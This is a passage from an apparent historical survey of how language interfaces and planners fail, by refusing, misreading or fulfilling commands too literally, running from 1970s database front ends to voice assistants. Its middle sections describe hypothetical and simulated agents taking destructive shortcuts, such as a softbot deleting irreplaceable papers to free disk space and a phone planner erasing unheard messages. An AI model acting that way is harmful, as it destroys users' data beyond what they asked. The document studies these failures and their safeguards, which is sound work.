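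The approval step may have helped, because a student could reject a bad query before it ran, but Tennant does not report how often anyone did. He also found the restated queries hard to follow, since they mirrored the layout of the database, which the students had never seen. PLANES could not interpret its own paraphrases when someone typed them back in. The students probably also caught many errors by using their knowledge of aircraft and the blank table in front of them. A wrong reading in this test usually wasted a minute and left the student with no false belief, but that depended on an alert person checking the result and on the program only looking things up.

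The 68.4% probably overstates how well PLANES worked. The students' individual rates ran from 39.1% to 89.4%, and some of the highest came from repetition. One problem asked for a plane's NOR hours in every month of 1973. One student got the whole year with a single question, which counted as one success, while another asked month by month and scored twelve. Students who solved the problem in one or two questions had overall rates about 20% lower than those who went month by month. Students who were understood more often also didn't tend to solve more problems. Tennant concluded that people adapt so quickly to a program's limits that a success rate is a poor guide to what they wanted from it.

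### Two systems that counted only the stops

Around the same time, Bozena Henisz Thompson of the California Institute of Technology tested REL, an interface that let users add their own definitions. Her subjects had to load cargo onto US Navy ships, using real data. Thompson's *Evaluation of Natural Language Interfaces to Data Base Systems* reports that REL parsed 1,093 of 1,615 messages, or 68%. Vocabulary errors were the most common, with 161 cases, followed by punctuation with 72, grammar with 62 and spelling with 61; another 12 errors were bugs.

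Most of these make a strict program stop. If a word is missing or a comma is misplaced, the user gets no result and tries again. Once Thompson's subjects had found a form that worked, they often went back to short, repetitive sentences, much as Tennant's did. A refusal can also drive a user away entirely. Tennant had earlier built an interface called the Automatic Advisor, which answered questions about university courses. One user kept typing "deal with", a phrase it did not know, even though it repeatedly asked him to rephrase, so the program was useless to him.

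Thompson cites Fred Damerau's statistics on TQA, an IBM system that the city planning department of White Plains, New York, used in 1978. Of 788 queries, TQA completed 513, or 65%. Damerau recorded 147 parsing failures, 119 failed lookups, 61 cases where the database held nothing relevant and 39 program errors. These add up to more than the 275 incomplete queries, so the categories must overlap.

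| System | Inputs counted | Handled | Refused or stopped | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | 111 | 78% answered correctly | 22% failed, with no division between the two | (see left) |
| PLANES | 402 | 68.4% processed properly | 2.5% | 29.1% |
| REL | 1,615 | 68% parsed | 32% | not counted |
| TQA | 788 | 65% completed | 35% | not counted |

The rows measure different things, even though the figures in the third column are similar. A parsed message is one that REL could turn into an instruction, and a completed query is one that TQA ran to the end. The system could have misread either. If Tennant had counted only what PLANES could interpret, he would have reported 97.5%. Thompson remarks that she had seen a user type "You lie" to the computer. This doesn't show that REL gave a wrong answer, but a wrong answer would explain the insult better than a refusal would.

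### Charging double for a wrong answer

The ATIS evaluations of the early 1990s, which the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored, put the two failures on one scale. Competing systems answered the same questions about flights, and the scorers sorted the responses into right answers, wrong answers and no answer. In the early rounds the main figure was a weighted error:

weighted error = share with no answer + 2 × share with a wrong answer

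A system that refused everything would have a weighted error of 100%, and one that got everything wrong would have 200%. Subtracting the weighted error from 100% gives the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the TrustSQL rule with a penalty of c = 1. Under this rule, a system gains by answering whenever its answer has a better than even chance of being right. If that chance is p, answering adds 2(1 − p) to the weighted error on average and refusing adds 1, so the two are equal at p = ½.

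On Tennant's figures, PLANES would have had a weighted error of 2.5 + 2 × 29.1 = 60.7%. If it had refused every question it misread, its weighted error would have fallen to 31.6%, but its success rate would have stayed the same. The double weight for misread questions was a convention, however, and it suits looking up flights better than booking them.

### Walkers in a corridor

In all these tests, a misreading led to a wrong answer on a screen. In research on written directions, programs acted on what they read, though still in simulation. For *Walk the Talk*, MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers (2006) collected 786 sets of route instructions that six people had written for three virtual buildings. Other people who followed the instructions reached the right place 69% of the time. The researchers' program, MARCO, did so 61% of the time.

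MARCO carried out the stated steps and also inferred steps that the writer had left out, such as turning to face a corridor before walking down it. When the researchers limited it to the explicit actions, its success rate fell to 28%. People leave out a great deal when they give directions, so a program that follows only the stated steps mostly ends up in the wrong place.

Later programs learned from examples how to interpret directions. Chen and Mooney (2011), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, reported success on about 54% of single sentences but only 16% of complete routes. Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, raised these to about 65% and 32%. Success is lower on complete routes because errors compound. After one wrong turn, the program follows "take the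 second left" from the wrong junction.

A run failed if the walker finished anywhere except the intended spot. Stopping one step short counted the same as going to the far end of the building, so we can't tell from these scores how often the programs gave up and how often they went wrong. The difference would matter a good deal to people sharing a corridor with a real robot, who, unlike Tennant's students, would not see a paraphrase before it acted.

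### Which failures reached print

Such tests were rare. Tennant reviewed the 42 papers on language at the 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and found that only four described any attempt at evaluation beyond a few examples of correctly analysed language. The other 38 contained no example of language that a program had mishandled. At the next conference, in 1979, he excluded two papers of his own and found that 35 of the other 38 did not mention evaluation. One of the three that did described a program that skimmed stories from a news wire and understood about 10% of them.

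Papers usually described a program and then listed about 20 sentences it had handled, without explaining where the sentences came from. To find out how far such examples generalise, Stanley Petrick took constructions from SHRDLU's published dialogue, combined them into new sentences with no new words or concepts, and asked Winograd which ones the program could process. Winograd thought it could process few of them. This fits his later remark that he had prepared the dialogue line by line.

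Even careful tests left out some failures. LADDER answered questions about a naval database, and its evaluators gave each user a packet to read, 90 minutes of training and a critique of 39 practice queries. They lost the data for one of the 13 users and discarded the data for two others who had made little or no headway. They were still unusually frank in printing 76 utterances that LADDER would not accept. LADDER could give the distance between the ship PECOS and Honolulu, for instance, but rejected the question if the user left out "the" before "distance" or named Honolulu first.

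This selection probably hides misreadings more than refusals, which would distort the balance between them. A refusal can look good in print. SHRDLU's question about which pyramid the user meant is one of the attractive moments in the dialogue. RENDEZVOUS, another database interface of the period, appeared in print with inputs it could not accept, and Tennant suspected that its designers had included them to show off its clarification dialogues. Nobody had a similar reason to print a misreading, such as a question about malfunctions that got back a list of codes. Refusals are also easier to count, and REL and TQA each have a figure for the inputs that stopped the program but none for the inputs it got wrong.

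So the claim that early interpreters mainly refused rests on a record that probably overstates refusals. The claim is still plausible for LUNAR, which usually had to account for the whole sentence before it could answer, a requirement that PRECISE later made strict. It is wrong for PLANES, which misread questions nearly twelve times as often as it refused them in the only count here that separates the two failures. PLANES was no more capable than LUNAR, but its designers let it skip words and fill gaps, and they assumed that whatever a user typed was a sensible question about the database. When students asked about pilots or maintenance crews, which the database did not cover, PLANES could not understand enough of the question to tell them so.

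## Literal fulfilment in early query systems and planners

A query system can take a question literally, answer it truthfully and still mislead the person who asked. Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, illustrates this with an invented exchange about a university course, CIS500. The user asks which students got an F in it in spring 1977, and the system replies "Nil", meaning an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the system answers no. The user asks how many people passed, and the system answers zero. The user finally thinks to ask whether the course ran that spring, and the system answers that it did not.

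All four answers are true, and the system misread none of the questions. But a user who stopped after the second answer would believe the whole class had passed. This is literal fulfilment in a system that can only look things up. Kaplan called it "stonewalling" and thought most English-language query systems of the time did it, because their designers assumed that a correct direct answer was always helpful. He made up the exchange, so it shows that a designer had recognised the failure, but not how often users ran into it.

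### What a question takes for granted

Kaplan's repair starts from the conversational convention that a speaker should ask questions that leave the hearer more than one possible answer. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" meets this condition only if the speaker thinks Sandy took the exam, because a speaker who knew otherwise would already know the answer was no. So the hearer can infer from the question alone that the speaker believes Sandy took it.

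Kaplan defines a presumption of a question as a proposition that follows from all but one of its direct answers. For example, if answering "yes" to a question implies that Sandy took the exam, but answering "no" doesn't, the question presumes that Sandy took it. When a presumption is false, the correct answer is the one that doesn't imply it. If Sandy didn't take the exam, a bare "no" is therefore true, but it doesn't correct the questioner's mistaken belief that Sandy took it.

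Kaplan's program, CO-OP, works out presumptions from the structure of the sentence. It turns "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" into a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. The sets are linked by the relations in the sentence, such as "got" between students and Fs. To answer the question, CO-OP searches the database for combinations that fit the whole chain and prints any it finds.

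If CO-OP finds none, it runs each of the nine shorter stretches of the chain (four single sets, three pairs and two triples) as a separate query. Anyone who asks the question in good faith must expect each stretch to return something. If the database has no linguistics courses, the pair "courses, Linguistics" returns nothing, and neither does the triple that contains it, "Fs, courses, Linguistics". CO-OP reports the smallest stretch that failed, replying "I don't know of any linguistics courses." For the CIS500 question, the same check should reveal in the first reply that the course wasn't given, if the parser links the course to the term.

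CO-OP does all this without a model of the user's mind. It keeps no record of who is asking or why, and would compute the same presumptions for any user. Kaplan distinguishes between inferences drawn from wording, like these, and inferences that need knowledge of the subject. He thought the first kind needed much less programming and could often give similar results. His procedure for finding presumptions works on a new database without changes, and it adds no time to queries that succeed.

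Relying on the wording also limits the check. One of Kaplan's examples, "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?", presumes that the banquet served hard liquor. No word stands for the supply of liquor, so the chain would have no link for it. The check also runs only after an empty result, so a partial result can hide a false presumption. If the registrar had entered only half of the CIS500 grades, the first question would return a few names, and the user would take them for the complete list.

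Kaplan prints a session with a real database, which the National Center for Atmospheric Research used to keep track of its projects and their sponsors. The imagined user, the head of a computer science department looking for research money, asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. The answer is nothing, and CO-OP finds no failed presumption, so it offers a list of everything NASA Headquarters sponsors. The suggestion is sensible, but CO-OP produced it by dropping a condition from the question. It had no information that the user wanted funding, and the list was not very promising. *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent* (Cheikes, 1989) describes a later project at Kaplan's university, the University of Pennsylvania, that aimed to have such systems recognise a questioner's goals, plans and needs.

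### A softbot told to free disk space

A planner that satisfies a request too literally can destroy something, whereas a misleading answer from a query system leaves the database unchanged. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent, or "softbot", told to reduce disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of scientific papers, without backing them up to tape. In another example from the paper, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

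Weld and Etzioni made up both scenarios to illustrate a danger, but they had a real program in mind. Their group at the University of Washington had built the Internet Softbot, which ran commands in a Unix shell, sent email and manipulated files. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, repeat the disk example and trace the danger to the softbot's ability to plan. Its planner was sound, so any plan it produced would achieve the stated goal, given certain assumptions. But many plans can achieve the same goal with different side effects. For example, deleting old temporary files and deleting someone's only copy of a thesis both free disk space.

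The Softbot's designers tried to go beyond the literal words of a request by treating it as a hint about what the user wanted. If the user asked it to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU, the Softbot looked up every Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University and asked the user to choose only if there were several. This helped it find the right person and documents, but not identify what the user wanted left alone. Etzioni and Weld call their ideas about safety "as yet unimplemented".

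### Two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni propose giving the planner two kinds of standing instruction, *dont-disturb* and *restore*. A dont-disturb constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. To protect files that have no backup, the user would write:

dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any object. If something is on tape or is a file when the agent starts, at least one of those conditions must stay true. The agent may delete a file that is on tape, because it is still on tape afterward. If it deletes a file that is not on tape, both conditions become false.

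The exact definition compares each moment of the plan with the start. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives the command, and let Wⱼ be the state after step j of a plan with n steps. Let C be the protected condition, and let θ be a way of filling in its variables, such as f = paper.tex. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

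The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true in the state on the left. A dont-disturb constraint doesn't require the agent to make C true where it was already false. If the constraint protects the privacy of Gore's files and one of them is already public, the agent can leave that one public, but it can't expose any others. Dont-disturb constraints also never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Ordinary constraints can contradict one another, and no general procedure can always detect when they do.

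Restore is weaker. It requires only that the agent clean up by the end, and it gives way to the user's goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

With restore(compressed(f)), an agent that uncompresses old mail to search it must compress it again afterwards. The second half of the condition lets a file stay uncompressed if the user has asked for that. A user's order therefore takes priority over restore, but dont-disturb takes priority over the order, so the agent should refuse to free disk space if the only way to do it is to delete valuable files that are not on tape.

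### Four repairs for "rm paper.tex"

Suppose the softbot is looking for ways to free space and considers the Unix command "rm paper.tex", which deletes that file. Before adding any action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the two would conflict. Deleting paper.tex breaks the constraint exactly when the file is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs.

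1. It can disavow the threat if the effect was already true at the start. For instance, if paper.tex were a scratch file that the softbot had created a moment earlier, deleting it would only return things to how they were. But the user's paper existed at the start, so this repair fails.
2. It can confront the threat if the harmful effect happens only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false when the action runs. The command rm removes the file unconditionally, so this fails too.
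3. It can evade the threat by making the other half of the constraint true. The planner adds a new subgoal, that paper.tex be on tape, and archives the file before deleting it.
4. It can refuse the action, go back and look for another way to free space.

So the softbot must either back up the paper first or leave it alone. Checking each action is quick, because the time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Finding a whole plan may take longer, though, because ruling out the easy plans can force the planner to look much further for a safe one, and the search may never end.

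With restore, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds cleanup goals for whatever the plan disturbed. It skips any cleanup goal it can't achieve. It can therefore choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when another method would have left none. Weld and Etzioni say that this didn't happen in the cases they examined, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse. Deleting the only copy of a file is an obvious exception.

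### Constraints that miss something

The tape constraint protects paper.tex only because somebody thought of deletion and wrote a rule against it. Suppose the softbot could also free space by emptying a file while leaving its name in the directory. The constraint would allow this, because paper.tex would still be a file. The user would lose the paper even though the planner had satisfied both the goal and the safety rule as written. Somebody could add a second rule to protect the contents of files, but they would first have to think of this case too.

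Weld and Etzioni openly made other assumptions too. They assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has predictable results. None of this holds on a computer that many people share. If nothing else changes the world, an agent that does nothing always passes the dont-disturb test, so the test misses the problem with the robot arm that keeps pressing on someone's hand. Weld and Etzioni considered agents that would prevent harm by others, but expected users to find this extremely annoying. Such an agent might also clean up after a person who was still working.

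They also wanted agents to use valuable resources sparingly. But finding the plan that uses the least may require a planner to examine every plan that reaches the goal, so they left that problem open and accepted any plan that satisfied the goal and the constraints.

### "Delete my old messages"

Nine years later, both researchers helped build EXACT, a command interpreter that had to deal with side effects in ordinary requests. *A Reliable Natural Language Interface To Household Appliances* (Yates, Etzioni and Weld, 2003) describes how EXACT controlled a simulated Panasonic telephone with a built-in answering machine. The three researchers modelled 37 of the phone's actions from the manual and stored its state in a database of five tables.

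PRECISE, the parser that stops at any word it doesn't know, translates the request into SQL. If the request is a question, the database answers it. If it is a command, a translator turns the SQL into a goal, and a general-purpose planner called Blackbox looks for a sequence of button presses that achieves it. Like SHRDLU, EXACT can refuse at either stage. If PRECISE finds no reading, EXACT reports that it doesn't understand. If Blackbox finds no plan, EXACT reports that the phone can't do what the user wants. This happens when the user asks to mute a call, because the phone has no mute button.

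A query system translates the request "Delete my old messages" into an SQL command that changes every message marked Old to Blank. The shortest plan for doing this is to use the phone's single command for erasing all messages. This meets the stated goal, since no old messages remain, but it also erases the new ones.

The two earlier constraints don't solve this. A dont-disturb rule that protected messages would stop the phone from deleting any, even on request. A restore rule would require the phone to bring back a deleted message, which it can't do. So Yates and colleagues made the present state of the phone part of the goal:

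Goal = CWA(Ψ − {t} ∪ {t′})

Here Ψ is the set of all facts currently true of the phone, {t} is the set of table rows that the command should change, and {t′} is those rows after the change. CWA, for "closed-world assumption", adds the denial of every fact not in the set. The planner must therefore make the requested change, keep everything else that is true and add nothing new. Erasing every message no longer counts as success, because the goal now requires that the new messages still exist. The phone also can't respond to "call Sue" by recording a random greeting before it dials.

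If SHRDLU had been required to leave everything else unchanged, it would have had to refuse its first command, because it couldn't pick up the red block without moving the green one. An interpreter under this condition refuses any command with an unavoidable side effect. Yates and colleagues therefore let a designer exempt certain facts from the condition, but the designer then has to decide in advance which side effects are acceptable.

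### New messages that become old

Under the formula, a message that is New before the command should still be New afterwards, but the goal that Yates and colleagues print for this example lists every new message as Old. They don't comment on the difference, but the three actions they print may explain it.

The action delete-message works only on the message that is playing. To reach a message in the middle of the list, the phone has to start with play, which begins at message 1 and marks it Old. It then uses play-next, which marks the current message Old and moves to the following one. Deleting a message also moves playback to the following one. Suppose that message 2 is old and messages 1 and 3 are new:

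| Action | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Now playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | New | Old | New | none |
| play | Old | Old | New | 1 |
| play-next | Old | Old | New | 2 |
| delete-message | Old | Blank | New | 3 |
| play-next | Old | Blank | Old | 4 |

The phone can't reach message 2 without turning message 1 from New to Old, and none of the three actions can turn it back. If the goal had required message 1 to stay New, Blackbox would have found no plan with these actions, and EXACT would have told the user that the phone couldn't delete old messages. The printed goal allows the change, so this doesn't happen. But it also requires every new message to end up Old, which isn't needed to delete the old message. After the third action, the phone has already deleted the old message and message 3 is still New. The plan has a last step only because of the extra requirement.

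This could matter to someone who had not yet heard those messages, because the phone would no longer class them as new. If the person gave the same command the next day, EXACT would delete them. That would be correct by the phone's definition, under which a message is old once playback has passed it, but the user means messages they have listened to. Nobody lost a message this way, since the phone was a simulation. A confirmation step that listed the changes might expose the problem, but Yates and colleagues left confirmation for later work and worried that too much of it would be a nuisance.

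Yates and colleagues did foresee a different literal fulfilment. Someone who says "Play all messages" wants playback to happen and then stop, but someone who says "Turn on answering machine" wants the machine to stay on. If a goal only had to be true at some point during the plan, EXACT could turn the machine on and then off again. They found no principled way to tell from the wording which kind of request a user was making, so they treated each action as instantaneous and let playback end by itself.

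### What the EXACT test measured

Yates and colleagues gave seven graduate students and faculty members a short list of the phone's features and collected 72 sentences the participants might use to invoke them. The test used 61 of these. EXACT settled on a single interpretation for 50 of them (82.0%), and all 50 were correct. When it could ask the user to choose between two readings, recall rose to 86.9%, and with up to four readings it reached 88.5%. For example, "Turn up the volume" was ambiguous because the phone has separate volume settings for the ringer and the answering machine. The other seven sentences contained words missing from the lexicon.

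The eleven excluded sentences, such as "It's too loud", implied a goal without stating one. To act on that sentence, a program has to infer that the speaker wants less noise. If EXACT had declined all eleven, its recall on the full set would have been 50 out of 72, or about 69%. Declining would have been safe, because the phone would have stayed loud, but of little use to people who phrase requests this way. About one in seven of the collected sentences took this form.

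The 100% precision doesn't measure how often EXACT produced a result the user didn't want. The researchers labelled each sentence with its valid interpretations and checked whether EXACT had chosen one of them, so a plan that erased every message would count as a success if it started from the right SQL. Even the rate of misreadings is uncertain, because 50 correct answers out of 50 are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

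### Fewer changes, more obstruction

A planner can also allow some side effects but try to keep their number low. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) count as a side effect any fact that a plan changes and that isn't part of the goal. After reaching the goal, the planner must check off every fact outside the goal, with a one-point penalty for each one that has changed. An ordinary planner that minimizes the total penalty will then find the plan with the fewest side effects.

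They tested this in a small grid world in which a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. The truck can clean up to three squares, so its choice of plan affects where the animals can go afterwards.

| Plan for the truck | Facts changed | Animal goals blocked, out of 3 | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 17 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
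| Fewest changes | 13 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Fewest blocked goals | not reported | 1 | 38.0 seconds |

Reducing the number of changes didn't help the animals. In floortile, an adapted competition problem, the plan with the fewest changes altered two facts but blocked another agent's goal, while the ordinary plan altered six facts and blocked no goals. The researchers chose these toy problems because agents in them can get in each other's way, but the results still show that a planner can do more harm even when it changes less.

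The plan that left two of the three animal goals within reach required a list of what the others might want to do next, which EXACT never had. Klassen and colleagues wrote these lists by hand. Such a list is a very small human model, though here it models a beaver and a raccoon. It identifies which changes would matter to someone, but doesn't predict what anyone will do. The planner can still disrupt any goal that is missing from the list.

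### Why these failures seldom showed

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that research on classical planning largely overlooked the problem of incomplete goals because of how researchers wrote their test problems. The same person usually wrote the model and the goal together. The model contained what the task required, and the goal covered the parts of the model that should change. This may explain why the literature on planners has few examples of literal fulfilment, even if it is a natural result of planning.

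Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a room. Someone who builds the planner's model by hand will include the robot, the parcel and the places where the robot can stand. They will probably add a rule to protect the vase in the robot's path if they think of it. Otherwise, the model will contain no vase, and no plan can break one in the simulation. A real robot following the plan could still smash the vase, and the planner would report success because it has no symbol for the damage.

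Klassen and colleagues point out that in the standard benchmarks of the International Planning Competition, the model is assumed to be complete and the goal is assumed to state everything people want. A planner can therefore score well on them even if it would be unsafe with an incomplete goal.

Neither of the 2022 papers surveys old planning problems to test this explanation, and one offers it only as a possibility, but it fits the programs described here. SHRDLU's side effects were visible because building towers required a model with several blocks, and because the user typed commands one at a time after Winograd had written the model. But nothing in that model could break or spoil. EXACT's phone did hold something a user could lose, and the first worked example raised that problem. But the people who wrote the test sentences had seen a list of the phone's features, which kept their requests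 close to what the model covered.

The Softbot came closest to doing real damage, since its model described files that people cared about. Few similar programs followed for some time. Shaked and Weld (2003), in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*, write that there had been little research on planners for software agents until shortly before their paper. The lack of reported disasters is weak evidence that such planners were safe, because few of them had access to anything valuable.

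An incomplete model also limits every repair described above, because a dont-disturb rule, a frozen state and a count of changes can refer only to what the model represents. None of them can protect a vase that the model leaves out. Klassen and colleagues expect that models learned from data may have a vocabulary large enough to include the vase, which would let a planner detect the damage. But they add that the person who sets the goal may never have looked at that vocabulary, and may expect the planner to avoid breaking vases without being told.

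## What the commands can affect: shells, flight computers, voice assistants and coding agents

Weld and Etzioni's softbot that deletes irreplaceable files to free disk space is hypothetical, but people have been losing files to the Unix shell it would have used since the 1970s. The shell reads typed commands and starts other programs to carry them out. It is a simpler interpreter than SHRDLU, with no English grammar, no search for plans and no record of what the user has been talking about. If SHRDLU's failures were harmless because it was simple and literal, the shell's failures should be harmless too.

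### One stray space

Compilers leave behind object files, which have names ending in ".o" and which anyone can regenerate. To delete them, a programmer types `rm *.o`. The shell replaces `*.o` with every file name ending in ".o" and passes the list to `rm`, which deletes the files.

Suppose the programmer accidentally types a space after the asterisk, making the command `rm * .o`. The shell now reads two items because of the space. The asterisk on its own matches every file in the directory except hidden ones, and ".o" is the name of a single file. If the directory holds main.c, main.o and notes.txt, rm deletes all three, and only then normally reports an error because it can't find a file called ".o".

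This is literal fulfilment of a mistaken command, whereas in EXACT's case the user's request was correct and the planner could have satisfied it too broadly. The shell cannot detect the mistake because `rm * .o` is as well formed as `rm *.o`.

PRECISE could refuse so often because most strings of English words match nothing in a restaurant database. In the shell, almost any string is a legal command if its first word names a program. The shell can report that a program or file doesn't exist, but it doesn't check whether every word fits, as PRECISE does. Its designers wanted short commands, which have little redundancy, so a routine command can be one keystroke away from a destructive one. In English, "delete the object files" and "delete everything" differ by much more than a keystroke.

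People have added checks over the years. With the option -i, rm prompts for confirmation before deleting each file, which is so tedious that many users leave it off or answer "yes" by habit. Another shell, zsh, requires confirmation for a bare `rm *`, which would catch the stray space. Its human model is little more than the assumption that people seldom mean to delete everything. The GNU version of rm blocks `rm -rf /`, which would erase the whole disk, but not `rm -rf /*`, because the shell replaces the pattern with a list of directories before rm starts, and the forbidden "/" is no longer there. This rule has the same weakness as the one that protected paper.tex from being deleted but not from being emptied.

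### The missing backup files

Warren Teitelman took the opposite approach with DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which he wrote for Interlisp, a programming system of the 1970s. DWIM ran automatically whenever evaluating an expression caused certain errors. Teitelman reasoned that another Lisp programmer could fix many of these errors, including misspellings and misplaced parentheses, without knowing what the program was for. DWIM guessed a correction from the context of the computation and the user's recent activity, including mistakes.

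That is a human model too, though a narrow one that fitted Teitelman best. According to *DWIM*, an entry in the hackers' dictionary known as the Jargon File, he wrote it to fix his own typos, and it often made a mess of other people's. The entry also describes a DWIM feature he added to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California. The editor there marked backup files with a dollar sign at the end of the name. A colleague who wanted to free disk space typed `delete *$`, which should have deleted only old backups, but there were none.

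A strict interpreter would have reported that nothing matched and stopped, but DWIM took the command to mean `delete *` and started deleting every file. The colleague halted the machine after losing about half a dozen files, according to FOLDOC's *DWIM*, a copy of the same entry in an online computing dictionary. The story is hacker folklore, with no log or report to support it, and has probably been embellished. Still, a program of this design could easily fail this way.

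The two deletions support opposite conclusions about literalness. Some idea of what people usually want would have saved the files from `rm * .o`, but in Teitelman's story a guess about what someone wanted destroyed the files. In both cases the command took effect at once and could not be reversed. *Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) treated repairing errors and undoing changes as parts of one system, and DWIM had a cautious mode that asked before making a correction. A wrong guess does little harm when the user can reject it beforehand or undo it afterwards. Neither safeguard appears in the story about the file system.

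### One letter on the approach to Cali

On the evening of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 that had left Miami almost two hours late, was descending toward Cali, Colombia. The airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains of up to 14,000 feet. When the controller offered a landing on runway 19, which the crew could reach directly from the north, the captain accepted and immediately asked for a lower altitude.

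The approach led past a radio beacon called Rozo, which the pilots' chart marked "R". Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian account, concludes that one of the two pilots entered "R" in the flight management computer, which can steer the aircraft along a route of stored points. The computer listed 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first. The pilot selected the top one, Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles away, and executed the change. The aircraft turned left toward Romeo while continuing to descend.

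Rozo was not on the list. The Colombian government had assigned the letter R to both beacons, but the navigation database could not hold two entries under one identifier in the same country. The supplier, Jeppesen Sanderson, entered Romeo first because Bogotá is the larger city. Its computer then rejected "R" for Rozo as a duplicate, so the company entered Rozo under its full name. Pilots had to type all four letters to find it, and the evidence indicates that this crew did not know that.

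This was a misreading, since "R" meant one beacon on the chart and another in the computer, though the pilot completed it by choosing from the list. Like PRECISE, the computer let the user choose between readings, but the right one was not on the list. The rule against duplicates was also a kind of refusal, meant to keep the data unambiguous. It had rejected an entry in an office long before the flight, and the pilots had no sign of this in the cockpit.

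The pilots also had a chance to catch the error in the cockpit. When investigators entered "R" in a simulator, a dashed white line ran off the map toward the east-northeast, and the simulated aircraft turned only after they executed the change. American Airlines required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change. One of the pilots skipped this check, which Aeronautica Civil attributed mainly to time pressure the crew had put on itself. People in a hurry are most likely to skip a confirmation step, whether this one or Wu's restated question.

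After flying east for about a minute, the crew turned right to get back on course, but a mountain was now between the aircraft and the runway. The ground proximity alarm sounded, and the pilots applied full power and raised the nose. The voice recording ended 13 seconds after the alarm began. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

Two other literal behaviors contributed. Earlier in the descent, the captain had entered a direct route to the Cali beacon. According to FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, this removed the intermediate points from the map display, including Rozo and the next reporting point, Tulua. The computer had done what the captain asked, since a direct route has no intermediate points. But the crew still needed Tulua, and they later spent valuable time looking for it after they had passed it.

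The crew of Flight 965 had extended the speed brakes, which are panels on the wings, for the descent, and nobody retracted them when the plane tried to climb. A pilot using full power to clear a ridge would almost certainly not want the speed brakes out. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended studying automatic retraction for existing aircraft and requiring it during such escape maneuvers on newly certified ones. Automatic retraction would build one small, very safe guess about the pilot's intentions into the aircraft. Investigators could not determine whether retracting the brakes would have saved the flight.

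The one-letter entry was only one of the causes of the crash. The crew accepted an approach they had no time to prepare for and carried on after losing track of their position, and Cali had no approach radar that could have shown a controller the turn. The official findings, as reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, list the crew's hurry, the speed brakes, the dropped waypoints and the mismatched names among the contributing factors. Aeronautica Civil found the choice of Romeo understandable and was more critical of the failure to verify it.

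Refusing the command would not have been entirely safe either. If the computer had rejected "R", the aircraft would have kept descending along the valley, which was much better than turning toward the mountains, but someone would still have had to decide what to do next. A check on the destination would have been more useful. Whatever the pilot's reason for typing the letter, the computer could have warned that the selected beacon was far off the route of an aircraft already close to landing. The FAA later required airliners to carry systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can warn of high ground well before older alarms.

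### Four misheard phrases in Portland

Unlike a program that takes typed commands, a voice assistant has to determine whether someone is giving it a command at all. In May 2018, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that an Amazon Echo had recorded a couple's private conversation about hardwood floors in a house in Portland, Oregon, and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out when the employee phoned and told them to unplug their devices.

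Amazon's explanation was that Alexa, the assistant in the Echo, had misheard background talk four times in a row.

| What Alexa took the speech to be | What it did next |
|---|---|
| Its own name | Began listening for a command |
| "Send message" | Asked aloud who should receive it |
| A name in the contact list | Asked aloud whether that person was right |
| "Right" | Sent the recording |

These errors were hardly independent, because they happened in the same conversation and each question narrowed the replies Alexa was listening for. A program waiting for a contact's name compares whatever it hears with a list of names, and one waiting for a yes or a no has even fewer options. If the errors had been independent, each with a chance of one in a hundred, the whole chain would have happened once in 100 million tries.

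Alexa asked two clarifying questions, as SHRDLU did about the pyramids, but SHRDLU waited for a typed reply. Alexa took background conversation as its answer, from people who apparently had not heard the questions. It could have required the wake word again before sending anything, or treated a doubtful "right" as a no. Either safeguard would have turned the last misreading into a refusal, which would have been harmless in this case because nobody wanted to send a message.

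### Advice that a listener may act on

The database interfaces looked safe partly because answering a question, unlike sending a recording, doesn't seem to be an action. Timothy Bickmore and colleagues tested the safety of answers to medical questions in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018). They gave 54 adults medical situations to ask Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant about. The participants used their own words and tried as often as they liked, until they either named the action they would take or gave up. The researchers then rated each action on a standard scale of patient harm.

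The participants reached a decision in 168 of 394 tasks (43%). The action they chose could have caused some harm in 49 of those tasks (29%) and death in 27 (16%). Those are about 12% and 7% of all the tasks.

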